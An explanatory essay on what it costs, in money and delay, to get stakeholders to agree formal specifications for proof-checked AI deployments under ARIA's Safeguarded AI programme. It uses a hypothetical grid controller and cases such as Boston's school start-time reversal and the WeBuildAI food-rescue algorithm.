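# The cost and delay of agreeing stakeholder specifications for verified AI deployments

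## What a verified deployment asks of its stakeholders

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (David "davidad" Dalrymple, 2022) proposes a way to get useful work out of a very capable AI system without having to trust it. People and AI assistants first build a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the system will act. The people the system will affect say what they want it to achieve and avoid, and AI assistants help them turn those wishes into a specification, a formal statement that often includes a limit on the probability of harm. Another AI then searches for a way of acting that meets the specification. The system may act only after a proof checker, a program simple enough for people to verify, accepts a proof that this way of acting meets the specification. An AI system operating under such a proof is a verified deployment, and the proof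 is reliable only to the extent that the world model is accurate.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, took up the idea in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director.

The mathematics is hard and may fail. Even if it works, a method for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications is still dangerous if the specifications leave out what some of the affected people want. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, calls this risk substantial. The remedy is to have the stakeholders, the people or groups whose wishes ought to count, agree on the specifications. That takes money and months, and nobody benefits from the system in the meantime, which raises the question of whether the cost and delay cancel out the benefit.

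### A regional grid as the running example

In a hypothetical case, a region wants an AI controller to balance its electricity grid. The controller would keep supply equal to demand from moment to moment by dispatching power stations and batteries and by shifting flexible loads such as car chargers. It would be worth £200 million a year compared with how the grid runs now. The three stakeholders are the grid operator, the region's households and its hospitals.

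The £200 million figure and the stakeholders are illustrative, but the sector is a real candidate. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives grid balancing as an example application, and the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* is a Safeguarded AI project on small flexible devices at the edge of Britain's grid. Its researchers report that the lack of safety guarantees has kept system operators from adopting AI controllers. The £200 million reflects Dalrymple's preference for application areas with benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

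The operator wants low running costs and equipment that stays within its limits. Households want cheap power and warm homes, and hospitals want a supply that never fails. Somebody, probably the households, has to pay for reserve capacity that stands idle in case a hospital needs it. No controller is best for all three parties, so they have to agree on a compromise.

At £200 million a year, the benefit lost is about £550,000 for each day without the controller and nearly £17 million for each month. The cost of delay is the benefit lost because a deployment starts later than it could have. Only delays on the critical path, the chain of tasks that fixes the earliest possible start date, incur this cost. If the operator needs eighteen months to install new meters anyway, a year of consultation alongside that work adds only the cost of staff time. If the controller could otherwise have started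 tomorrow, the same year of consultation costs £200 million in lost benefit.

### From a wish to a running controller

Dalrymple's 2022 proposal starts from a set of "human representatives" without settling who they are. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie asked whether the parties would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each would carry. A regional grid is an easier case, but somebody still has to decide whether the hospitals also represent patients on dialysis at home.

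Once the representatives are present, an agenda-setting system helps them agree which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. This takes meetings, and it is the first thing they must consent to. If a hospital regards its own supply as non-negotiable, for example, the representatives must decide whether to accept that before the bargaining starts.

The next stage is building the world model. AI services called modellers propose pieces of it, drawing on data and people's ideas, and people review the pieces much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers look for sequences of events that the model allows but that would astonish a human expert, since these are likely to be mistakes. Where nobody can put a single probability on something, the model keeps a range, and a proof has to hold across all of it. A version-control system tracks changes and records who has approved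 each piece, where people defer to one another and where they have agreed to disagree. Experts put in most of the hours at this stage. The other parties also give their consent, sometimes to parts of the model they haven't read, as when a household representative defers to the operator's engineers on how transformers behave.

Kolly and Segerie expected people to check the model line by line. As a precedent for review on that scale, Dalrymple cited Google's codebase, where, by his account, at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. This is fair evidence that such a review can be done, but it is less reassuring about cost, since Google pays its reviewers and has been reviewing code for decades.

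The parties then state their desiderata, the individual things they want achieved or avoided. Collecting these by interview, workshop, survey or AI interviewer is called elicitation. In Dalrymple's design, AI services called elicitors help people express their desiderata in the language of the world model. Some elicitors look for futures that satisfy every desideratum on the list but would still appall people. They show these futures to the stakeholders, who add what they forgot. Every party has to give time to this more than once, because each addition can open a new gap. Dalrymple hoped to keep the list short, hypothesizing that a modest set of coarse safety desiderata is enough to prevent catastrophe.

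Turning an informal wish into a statement that a proof checker can use is formalisation. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis contains a specimen, which in slightly simplified notation runs:

Pr over ω [ there is a person v such that Harmed(v) if the AI controller runs, and not Harmed(v) if it does nothing ] < 10⁻⁴

ω stands for everything the world model leaves to chance, such as weather, breakdowns and demand. The formula compares two worlds with the same ω, one with the controller and one without. The probability that anyone is harmed only because of the controller must be at most one in ten thousand.

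Nearly every symbol in the formal specification depends on a decision that belongs to the stakeholders. They have to decide whether a ten-minute power cut counts as a harm, since it might harm a patient on a home ventilator but hardly affect the neighbour. They also have to decide the period over which the limit applies. If it covers a single day, and days are independent, the chance of harming someone over a year is about 3.6 per cent, which a hospital may not regard as safe. The most dangerous ambiguity is in the words "does nothing". The comparison is sensible if they mean that the operator continues with its present methods. If they mean that nobody balances the grid, the comparison world has a regional blackout that harms nearly everyone, so almost any controller passes.

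A second version-control system holds the parties' preferences, or desiderata. These also need updating when the world model changes, because preferences written against the old model have to be rewritten to fit the new one, which programmers call a rebase. Suppose the modellers add home batteries to the grid model. "No household loses supply for more than an hour" was clear before, but it is now unclear whether a house running on its own battery counts as having lost supply. Only the households can answer that, so somebody has to go back and ask them.

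From here the software works largely alone, so this stage takes computing time but few hours from stakeholders. A learning algorithm looks for policies (rules for acting) that do well under various weightings of the parties' desiderata. A verified simulator feeds it pessimistic scenarios, and a checker confirms which policies stay within the agreed limits. In the 2024 version, an AI may search for the proof by any method, since the checker examines only the finished proof.

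The bargaining solver takes the surviving policies and computes what each party gains from each one. In bargaining theory, gains are usually measured from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no bargain is reached. For the grid, this is normally current operation. The solver discards any policy if another would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The remaining policies form the Pareto frontier, and the solver selects one of them by a fixed rule. Dalrymple did not say which rule. The parties have little to do while the solver runs, but their consent matters more here than at any other stage, because they have to accept the rule and the numbers that represent their interests. If they wait to see the result first, any party it does not favour has a reason to object to the rule.

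In the last step before deployment, stakeholders review reports on the proposed policy and on what will happen without it. They decide by weighted majority vote, or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers, whether the policy is ready. If they approve it, it goes into service for a limited time. Otherwise, some of the earlier work starts again. Kolly and Segerie also describe a "revert", in which people withdraw a policy that malfunctions and repeat the earlier steps.

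The learning algorithm and the checker both need a specification, so the hours that stakeholders spend before the policy search tend to fall on the critical path. The desiderata have to be in the language of the world model, so elicitation can start while the modellers are still working but cannot finish before they do. Installing meters and training control-room staff can go on in the meantime. How much the specification delays the grid deployment therefore depends heavily on how much of that other work there is.

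### One policy for the world, or many deployments

There are two ways to read all this, and they lead to very different bills.

In the 2022 proposal, the sequence essentially runs once. The proposal is meant to end what Dalrymple calls the acute risk period, when somebody might build a catastrophic AI. A founding coalition agrees on a single top-level policy for the world, which assigns smaller tasks to short-lived subordinate systems. Kolly and Segerie called organising this gigantic negotiation politically challenging and complex, and they thought the major AI laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. Dalrymple answered that the bargain is part of the plan's appeal, because decision-makers will join a coalition more readily if they can see how it will govern the result and that it will leave everyone better off than a race. He conceded that the plan still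 needs a substantive answer to who gets bargaining power.

Stakeholders may have to agree to a policy more than once, because it expires. Dalrymple suggested that the coalition might set the time limit at some number of decades, while Kolly and Segerie gave a week as their example. If a policy lapsed every week, stakeholders would need to either give standing consent or approve it again each week.

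Safeguarded AI's central device is the "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted workflow that lets an autonomous system operate only within the limits agreed for a given application. *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), an ARIA call for proposals, describes a secure facility that keeps the most capable AI inside and produces narrower applications, each with a guarantee for its own context of use. The 2024 thesis includes a "sociotechnical gate", at which diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks, consider possible bargains and make a go/no-go decision on "any new deployment, release, or publication".

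The cost depends on how "any" is read. On the first reading, the world pays for one agreement and spreads the expense over everything the top-level policy ever does. On the second, the grid controller has to recover the cost of its own agreement from its £200 million a year, and the hospital scheduling system has to do the same from whatever it is worth. Ten regional grids with ten sets of hospitals need ten agreements, unless the later ones can reuse parts of the first. Each negotiation has much lower stakes, though, and far fewer people have a claim to take part.

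Cost estimates should use the second reading. In March 2024, Dalrymple marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated by the Safeguarded AI thesis, although he still regards the programme as an open agency architecture with a small "o". The second reading is also the one that already has budgets.

### What the programme has paid for, and what it dropped

The 2024 thesis divided the work into tools for models and proofs, machine learning, and applications. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration that would persuade the world's AI developers to accept the gatekeeper approach. He reckoned this would require verified systems to capture more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the process.

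In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to eighteen months of work on sociotechnical integration (*Safeguarded AI*, 2024). It planned a further £1 million for later studies of social impact. The call's open problems included how representative groups could deliberate about specifications and risk thresholds, and which bargaining methods could handle differences that discussion can't resolve. ARIA funded six teams. Two of the projects on its *Safeguarded AI* page for this area are plainly about agreeing a specification. Markus Brill's project at the University of Warwick is on aggregating safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya's at the AI & Democracy Foundation is on deliberative specifications. Others deal with related topics such as AI that follows the law and the governance of research organisations.

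The £3.4 million is a little under 6 per cent of the programme's budget. That somewhat understates the effort, because ARIA also put £14.2 million into software for storing and working with models and specifications. The call for that funding, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), lists eliciting formal safety specifications from diverse stakeholders among the software's uses.

The applications budget gives the best hint of what the early steps cost in a single sector. ARIA's call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £5.4 million in August 2024 for about ten pilots of twelve to fifteen months each. The teams were to learn what customers needed, elicit requirements, gather data and draft models and specifications by hand. Nine teams were at work by the following April, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The budget comes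 to somewhat over half a million pounds a pilot, or about one day of the illustrative grid's benefit. If the twelve to fifteen months all fell on the critical path, the delay would cost the grid between £200 million and £250 million. The comparison is rough, since ARIA allowed part-time work and the pilots covered much besides elicitation. They also stopped well short of a negotiated agreement. Still, the gap is so wide that delay looks like the larger danger by far.

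A second phase was to follow, with about £8.4 million for two to four teams, and ARIA hoped that one operator would be using a verified system in earnest by 2028, but the phase never opened. ARIA began to change direction in November 2025, when it stopped selecting an organisation to receive £18 million for machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving faster than he had expected, and that many of the abilities the money was meant to fund would probably emerge without it. In the months that followed, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of cyber-physical applications, its term for systems in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's reasons was that he now expected AI to change society sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology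 than in physical infrastructure.

Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann moved the £18 million into tools and judged a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The thesis still lists preference elicitation and aggregation as open challenges, and adds the difficulty that real information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is often partial. Ammann's test of success is whether specifications reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The programme ends in late 2027.

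The newest funding has gone to software. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million by November 2026. Funded teams work in eight-week sprints under the *Safeguarded AI* cybersecurity call. Software is a sensible place to try out proof tools, but these projects will probably show less about agreement among stakeholders, because users of a cryptographic library mostly want the same thing from it, whereas households and hospitals want different things from a grid. ARIA still lists grid balancing as a possible domain for a demonstration, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another applications call in 2027.

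As of December 2026, no known deployment has completed the whole sequence of elicitation, bargain, proof and controller in service. In one of the more advanced pilots that ARIA describes, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 professionals in the biopharmaceutical supply chain, built mathematical models of the processes they described and is now working with industrial partners. The interviews were a serious piece of elicitation, but all of the interviewees work in the supply chain, and the stakeholders also include the patients who wait for the medicines.

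## Choosing whom to consult and how much each party counts

Kolly and Segerie asked who the stakeholders would be, how much each would count, who would represent them, and how anyone would work out what each gains or loses in a given scenario. Dalrymple conceded that the plan had to say who gets bargaining power, and gave citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as examples.

That helps with representation but doesn't settle the weights, which are hard to separate from the choice of parties. Suppose the grid operator, the households and the hospitals have equal weight, so the hospitals have a third of the total. If patients on home dialysis are then added as a fourth party, the two medical parties together have half, even though medical needs haven't changed. A group that anticipates this has a reason to take part as several organisations. Weighting by head count removes that incentive,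 but then the households far outweigh the hospitals on every question.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the public. Where the public lacks the expertise, they would let advocacy groups or regulators represent it. They think the right weight for each stakeholder may differ between decisions, and they want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to set the weights. This would stop engineers from choosing weights that suit themselves. However, somebody has to choose the council too, and the council has to set the weights before any bargaining starts. Bachmann and colleagues also concede that their mathematics can help evaluate efforts to bring in marginalised groups but can't replace those efforts.

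### Who gets a seat

The quickest option is to write to existing organisations. For the grid, these might be a consumer group for the households and a health trust for the hospitals. Both have staff who know the subject, and they could probably start within weeks. But households may later object that they never asked the consumer group to speak for them.

A regional council has a better claim to represent households, and nobody has to pay to recruit it. But it has its own calendar, an election may replace its members during the talks, and its boundaries probably don't match the grid's. People also choose councillors mostly for reasons unrelated to reserve capacity.

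A citizens' assembly uses a lottery to pick members who roughly match the population, then gives them time to learn about the issue. Its members have no organisation to defend, which makes their conclusions easier for other households to accept. But it costs more than a letter to a consumer group and takes longer to set up. It is also poor at including small groups. If one person in 5,000 depends on a ventilator at home, an assembly of 100 has about a 2 per cent chance of including one of them.

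Referral, or snowballing, means asking each known stakeholder to name others. It costs little and can reach people a lottery would miss, because someone at the hospital knows who looks after the ventilator patients. But a referral doesn't give anyone the authority to speak for others. For the grid, it might be sensible to use a lottery or an elected body to represent households, and referral to find small groups that could lose a great deal.

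### Referral at a London university

The best-known test of referral comes from software engineering. *StakeNet* (Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein, 2010) tested a method of finding and ranking stakeholders on a University College London project that replaced separate access systems, for places such as the library and the fitness centre, with a single one. The project had more than 60 stakeholder groups and about 30,000 users.

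In one study, researchers asked known stakeholders to recommend other people and roles, and built a network from the recommendations. They then ranked people by standard measures of how central each person was in the network, such as PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages. In PageRank, each person passes a share of their own score to the people they recommend, so a recommendation from somebody with a high score counts more.

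Lim and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 68 stakeholders and reported that the method identified most of the relevant people and roles and ranked them accurately. It also identified a critical role that the project had overlooked, and they concluded that this omission had significantly affected the project's success.

In *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* (The Shape of Code, 2013), Derek Jones re-analysed the data from Lim's doctoral thesis on the same project. Lim had started with 22 names. Four rounds of referral brought 61 responses, which named 127 people in 70 roles. Lim had also used project documents and interviews to reconstruct a list of the 85 stakeholders who mattered, so at least 42 of the names from referral were surplus. Listing too many people is better than listing too few, since an unnecessary interview takes only a few hours.

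Jones compared the PageRank order of the roles with their order on Lim's reconstructed list. On a scale where 1 means identical orders, the correlation was 0.60 when people named others freely and 0.71 when they rated names on a ready-made list. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the two are hard to tell apart. Both indicate decent agreement, but Jones had to drop any role that appeared in only one of the two rankings, so they measure only how well the method ranks the roles it finds, not how many it misses.

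Timing is a bigger problem because the system had been running for about two years when the study began. People already knew who had turned out to matter, and Jones warned of hindsight bias. Asked at the start of a project, the same people might have named their line managers.

*StakeRare* (Lim and Finkelstein, 2012) extended the method from people to requirements, meaning the things a system must do. 87 stakeholders rated an initial list of requirements, and software then suggested others that had mattered to people with similar ratings, much as an online shop suggests books. This produced a more complete list than the project's own, with more accurate priorities, in a fraction of the time. At nearly £17 million a month, a similar time saving would matter to the grid, but the stakeholders in *StakeRare* were rating requirements for a system they could already see working.

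Later work has not widened the evidence much. *SAFFRON* (2018) tests a related method on the same London library card data, and *Req-Rec* (2025) uses a university enrolment system. Neither project involves a conflict as serious as one between some people's heating bills and other people's life support.

Influence on a project is a bad measure of how much somebody stands to lose, which is also a reason not to copy StakeRare's weighting. StakeRare multiplies each person's ratings by their influence, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the project will end up building. But a ventilator patient whom one nurse mentions would have a tiny PageRank score. Having an interest in a system also doesn't give somebody a claim on it. Jones's examples of roles with an interest in an access system include "criminal". Referral is a good way to find people for the grid negotiation, but somebody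 else should decide how much they count.

*Best practices for software maturity improvement* (2020), a case study of the European research network GÉANT, recommends snowballing too, and adds that a project should publish its list of stakeholders and their representatives and update it periodically. Publishing the list takes almost no effort and lets people who are missing from it complain while there is still time to add them.

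### Boston's school timetable

In Boston, the people who mattered most were easy to find, and the district consulted them. Its mistake had more to do with how it measured their losses.

Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 because each bus served several schools in turn. The district wanted teenagers to start later, which research links to better health and results. It also wanted fewer young children to get out after four. In a survey of thousands of parents and staff, the most popular start times were between 8:00 and 8:30, but starting every school at the same time would have made transport far more expensive.

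A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already won a competition to plan the district's bus routes. Its software assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes and matches buses to the routes. According to The 74, an education news site, the software did in 30 minutes what had taken a team of ten staff 3,000 hours. The abstract of *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the district ran 7 per cent fewer buses as a result.

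The team then helped to design new start times, which the city's School Committee approved on 6 December 2017. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that officials expected the share of secondary students starting after 8:00 to rise from 27 per cent to more than 94 per cent, and the share of elementary students getting out after 4:00 to fall from 33 per cent to 15 per cent. They also promised savings, without giving an amount, and said they would put the money back into classrooms.

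To achieve this, the plan changed start times at 84 per cent of the schools. Families learned their school's new time the night after the vote. One school's start was to move from 8:30 to 7:15, as WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes, and 17 elementary schools faced a shift of two hours or more. About 200 opponents went to a committee meeting, and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. On 22 December, sixteen days after the vote, the superintendent dropped the plan. In a letter to families, quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017), he admitted that the plan disrupted their schedules more than the district had intended.

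The district had done 18 months of outreach and held 17 meetings, according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Parents called the effort underwhelming. Much of what the district learned was about general preferences, such as which hours people liked and that start times ranked about midway among the things parents look for in a school. It could tell little from this about how a family would be affected if its child suddenly got out two hours earlier. One parent, Johannah Haney, calculated that after-school care for two children at a local YMCA cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

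The district had checked the plan for fairness and found that the changes did not correlate with race or income. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, still called the plan shameful, because parents of colour are more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. Both could be right, since the district had looked at who would get a new schedule, while the NAACP was considering how hard the same change would be for different people.

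A bargaining solver could make the same mistake. If it treated all elementary families as one party and measured their gain by the share of children getting out after 4:00, the large average gain would hide the loss to families at the 17 worst-hit schools. Treating those families as a separate party would reveal the loss, but somebody would have to know in advance which families to separate, and that depends on the policy. The list of stakeholders may therefore need review once there are candidate policies.

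About a week after the committee had voted, Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school's start time move by more than an hour from one year to the next. An algorithm can easily include such a rule as a constraint, though it might require some extra buses.

Dislike of algorithms doesn't explain much of this, because the district kept using the MIT team's routing software. K-12 Dive reported that when the team was a finalist for a 2019 operations research award, its MIT professor, Dimitris Bertsimas, said that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". That is true, but the parents could see the effect on their own families, and many were worse off than under the existing timetable, which was the disagreement point.

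San Francisco did better with similar methods. Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, from the Boston team, worked with Zhen Lian on software fast enough for district staff to explore many timetables themselves. Staff could then weigh community concerns without having to defend a single timetable. The district changed the start times of all 133 of its schools in August 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year on transport.

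San Francisco had less choice than Boston, so community input may not be the only reason its plan succeeded. California had passed a law requiring most high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 from 2022, so people who disliked the new timetable could no longer safely fall back on the old one. The planners also had Boston's failure to learn from. Two cities are too few to separate these explanations, but the comparison makes it hard to blame the mathematics for Boston's failure. It also suggests that faster software is most useful when people use it to revise a plan before the vote.

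### How an omission comes to light

Boston's objections came after the district had used up most of its time and goodwill. For the grid, an extra month spent looking for missing stakeholders costs nearly £17 million if it falls on the critical path. Suppose an objection after approval would force a year of rework, at a cost of £200 million. The extra month then pays for itself if it cuts the chance of such an objection by a little over 8 percentage points. Given Boston's experience, the extra month looks like a reasonable bet for a first deployment, though probably not for a tenth one in a similar region.

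Some people will go to court over who was consulted. In England, a judge can quash a public body's decision if the consultation behind it was unfair, and claimants normally have up to three months after the decision to bring a case. A proof that the controller meets its specification would be little help, since the complaint would be about who had a say in the specification.

Households can also refuse to take part. The controller saves money partly by shifting when cars charge, and owners who distrust it can switch that feature off. They don't have to organise or explain themselves, so the operator may mistake their distrust for apathy. If flexible household loads account for £60 million of the £200 million annual benefit, and half the households opt out, the region loses £30 million a year. After seven years, the loss exceeds the cost of a one-year delay.

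## Finding out what each party wants

After choosing the parties to the grid agreement, somebody has to find out what each party wants in enough detail to write it down formally. "Households want warm homes" is too vague. The drafter needs to know how cold is too cold, how long a cold spell can last, and what households would pay to avoid one.

The usual methods are interviews, workshops, scenarios and comparisons between pairs of options. An interview lets people explain their situation at length, and a good interviewer follows up on unexpected answers. The cost is mostly staff time. If each interview lasts an hour and takes another four hours to arrange, write up and compare with the others, a hundred interviews take 500 hours, or a little over three months of one person's work. More interviewers, human or AI, would shorten this, but they need to know enough about power systems to notice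 odd answers.

A workshop takes fewer staff hours per participant and lets people hear each other's reasons. However, its date depends on the busiest participant's schedule, and a confident engineer can easily dominate a discussion with tenants.

Scenarios help people who can't state a general rule. For example, if a power line fails on a January evening, the controller might have to either turn down the heating in 40,000 homes for an hour or use up the reserve that protects the hospitals. Most people have an opinion about which it should do. But each scenario takes work to write, and the modellers have to check that it could really happen.

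In a pairwise comparison, researchers show somebody two options and ask which is better. The answers are easy to give and easy to turn into the numbers the bargaining solver will need. They cover only the options the researchers included, so interviews usually have to come first.

### Interviews in the pharmaceutical supply chain

The closest case from Safeguarded AI is SAILS, HASH's pharmaceutical project. ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports that the team held more than 100 in-depth interviews during 2025 with at least 80 people from over 40 companies. These included multinationals, specialist logistics firms and technology start-ups.

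*AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) reported early findings at the end of April, when the team had interviewed about 35 people. Over the rest of the year, the team interviewed another five or six a month while also building models and looking for pilots. That pace is reasonable for busy professionals, but it would be slow for a £200 million grid controller project waiting to start.

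The team drew up possible applications as well as mathematical models, and wrote informal safety criteria for each application. One application is a controller for shipments of medicines that must stay cold. It would reroute or pause a shipment before it got too warm. Under the criteria, the controller must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a temperature breach, and it must not move stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one.

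These criteria are a good start, but they are not yet a specification. Taken literally, the first forbids a detour that would get a scarce medicine to a hospital in time if it adds a tiny risk to one shipment. The second requires ranking destinations, which means deciding whose needs come first.

Much of the effort goes into recovering knowledge that nobody has written down. ARIA describes decision rules that experts carry in their heads and negotiate informally. Practitioners told Pickering that they override their planning software because, for example, it is wrong about how long it takes to switch a production line between products. Interviews with the grid operator would probably produce similar corrections to the world model, as well as showing what the operator wants. They would therefore take longer than interviews with households, which is a reason to hold them early.

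Patients were not interviewed, and they might disagree with the industry, for example about whether to ship a medicine during a shortage while a quality review is still under way. Patients with no alternative might accept that risk more readily than those who could switch to another drug. The criteria for this application rule out "disproportionate harm" to particular patient groups, and patients have an interest in what counts as disproportionate. HASH was still exploring applications in 2025 and planned to refine the safety constraints with its industrial partners in 2026, which would be a good time to include patients.

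### The arithmetic of comparisons

Comparing every pair among n items takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements. Each item is paired with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Ten desiderata need 45 judgements and forty need 780.

How long this takes depends on how much thought people give each answer. In *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), people who were asked to think aloud while comparing got through 40 to 50 pairs in an hour-long session. At that rate, 780 pairs take 16 to 20 hours. In the online surveys in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people spent about eight seconds on a pair, so 780 pairs would take under two hours. Eight seconds seems too short for decisions that set a hospital's risk limits.

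Ranking items doesn't require asking about every pair. The software can build the list one item at a time. It asks whether the new item matters more than the one in the middle of the list so far, then repeats the question within the upper or lower half until it finds the right place. This takes at most 25 questions for ten items and 177 for forty. However, one wrong answer puts an item in the wrong half of the list, and later questions don't correct the error.

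Sampling saves more. Researchers describe each option by a few features and estimate how much each feature matters to the person. The simplest model gives an option x the score

u(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

where the x's are the features, such as minutes without power or pounds on the annual bill, and the β's are the person's weights. The person is assumed to prefer whichever option scores higher, so a computer can look for the weights that best fit a sample of answers. In the larger of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, five features of kidney patients gave 5.76 million possible comparisons, and participants saw 60 per session.

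The shortcut works only if the features are the right ones and their effects simply add up. A household might tolerate a cold evening or a power cut but find the two together unbearable. A simple sum would not reflect this unless someone included the combination as a separate feature.

Adaptive questioning, or active learning, chooses each question based on earlier answers. If a household would pay £20 a year to avoid a one-hour power cut but not £60, the next question should be about £40. Asking about £500 would be useless because the household has already refused to pay £60. This method can work very well, provided the household would give the same answers a week later.

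### A food charity builds an allocation rule

WeBuildAI turned the individual wishes of stakeholders in 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, into a working algorithm. The charity's volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The stakeholders had to settle a trade-off, because sending more food to places in greater need could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

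Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. They took the factors for the comparisons, such as travel time and local poverty, from interviews in an earlier project, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo. A cost estimate based on WeBuildAI should therefore include that earlier work.

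In the first session, participants compared pairs of possible recipients for an hour, and software estimated how much weight they gave each factor. In the second, they spent about an hour writing their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. Thirteen of them then made another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their models. In the third session, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes, participants saw where the trained model and their own scoring rule disagreed and chose the one that represented them better. In the last session, they tried out the combined algorithm.

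That comes to between four and five hours per person, plus homework. Participants received $10 an hour, so payments for the sessions probably totaled less than $1,000. But the sessions were spread over a year, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. Some of that year went to the research itself, including long interviews about how participants felt, so a team that only wanted the algorithm could have moved faster.

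In the finished system, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients of a donation, and a points system combines the rankings. The participants also had a say in how much each group's vote counts. On average they gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. Even the donors mostly put themselves last, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Households probably would not give themselves so little say over a grid that they pay for.

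Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 past donations through the algorithm. The median organisation received four donations instead of two, and the Gini index fell from 68 to 42, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 100 means that one organisation gets everything. Food did not travel farther. The result is encouraging, but the replay couldn't test whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

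The process also showed staff that they were wrong to assume volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave just as much weight to need. An operator who feels sure that households care only about their bills might learn something similar.

The method of asking also affected the answer. One staff member emphasised practical matters such as travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations, but put more weight on poverty and income when she wrote a scoring rule. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons. A participant from a recipient organisation kept his own rule because he thought policy should come from principles, even though it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the machine-learning model predicted 90 per cent. He had rejected the answers used to test the two models, so there is no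 obvious way to say which was more accurate.

The people who eat the food did not take part, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explained that these clients knew little about how the donations worked and that the charity, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Patients were missing from SAILS for similar reasons. The people at the end of the chain are the hardest to reach and need the most explanation before they can answer. For the grid, a ventilator patient probably fits that description better than the operator's engineers do.

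### Asking the same question again

All these methods assume that people would give much the same answer on another day. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as age-related life expectancy gains, dependants and time on the waiting list. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the 60 cases appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

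When nearly everyone agreed about a case, individuals were also consistent, choosing the same patient about 99 per cent of the time. On the controversial cases in the larger study, people made their own more frequent choice only 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Those figures make people look more consistent than they were, because even someone tossing a coin would score at least 50 per cent. Given how much the participants varied, two answers from the same person to the same controversial case would differ roughly one time in five.

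People don't seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they were less stable when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. Negotiations are about close calls like these, not about preferences that are obvious without an elaborate survey, such as households preferring cheap power to expensive power.

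The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the figure of about 74 per cent for models of two different people. Even models of an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 88 or 89 per cent, so some of the disagreement comes from training each model on only 60 answers.

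The grid's stakeholders may well give steadier answers than these participants, who were online survey workers with nothing at stake. A hospital engineer, for example, may have spent years thinking about backup power. The main results also rest on small samples, with 19 people in one study and 52 in the other. Some changes of mind are welcome, too. One WeBuildAI volunteer favoured large organisations in some comparisons and small ones in others, then decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. Elicitation had helped that person form a view, so the earlier answers were out of date.

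Adaptive questioning is less useful when preferences are unstable. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared two adaptive methods with randomly chosen questions, using simulated people so that they could control how preferences varied. When answers were noisy only because the options were close, the better adaptive method still learned faster than random questioning. It also recovered well after a change of preference if there were few features. With many features and a drastic change, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because their earlier questions were suited to preferences that no longer existed. The advantage also disappeared when the software used the wrong kind of model, such as a weighted sum for somebody who reasons by if-then rules.

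A mixture is probably sensible: adaptive questions to save time, and some random ones to check whether the model still fits.

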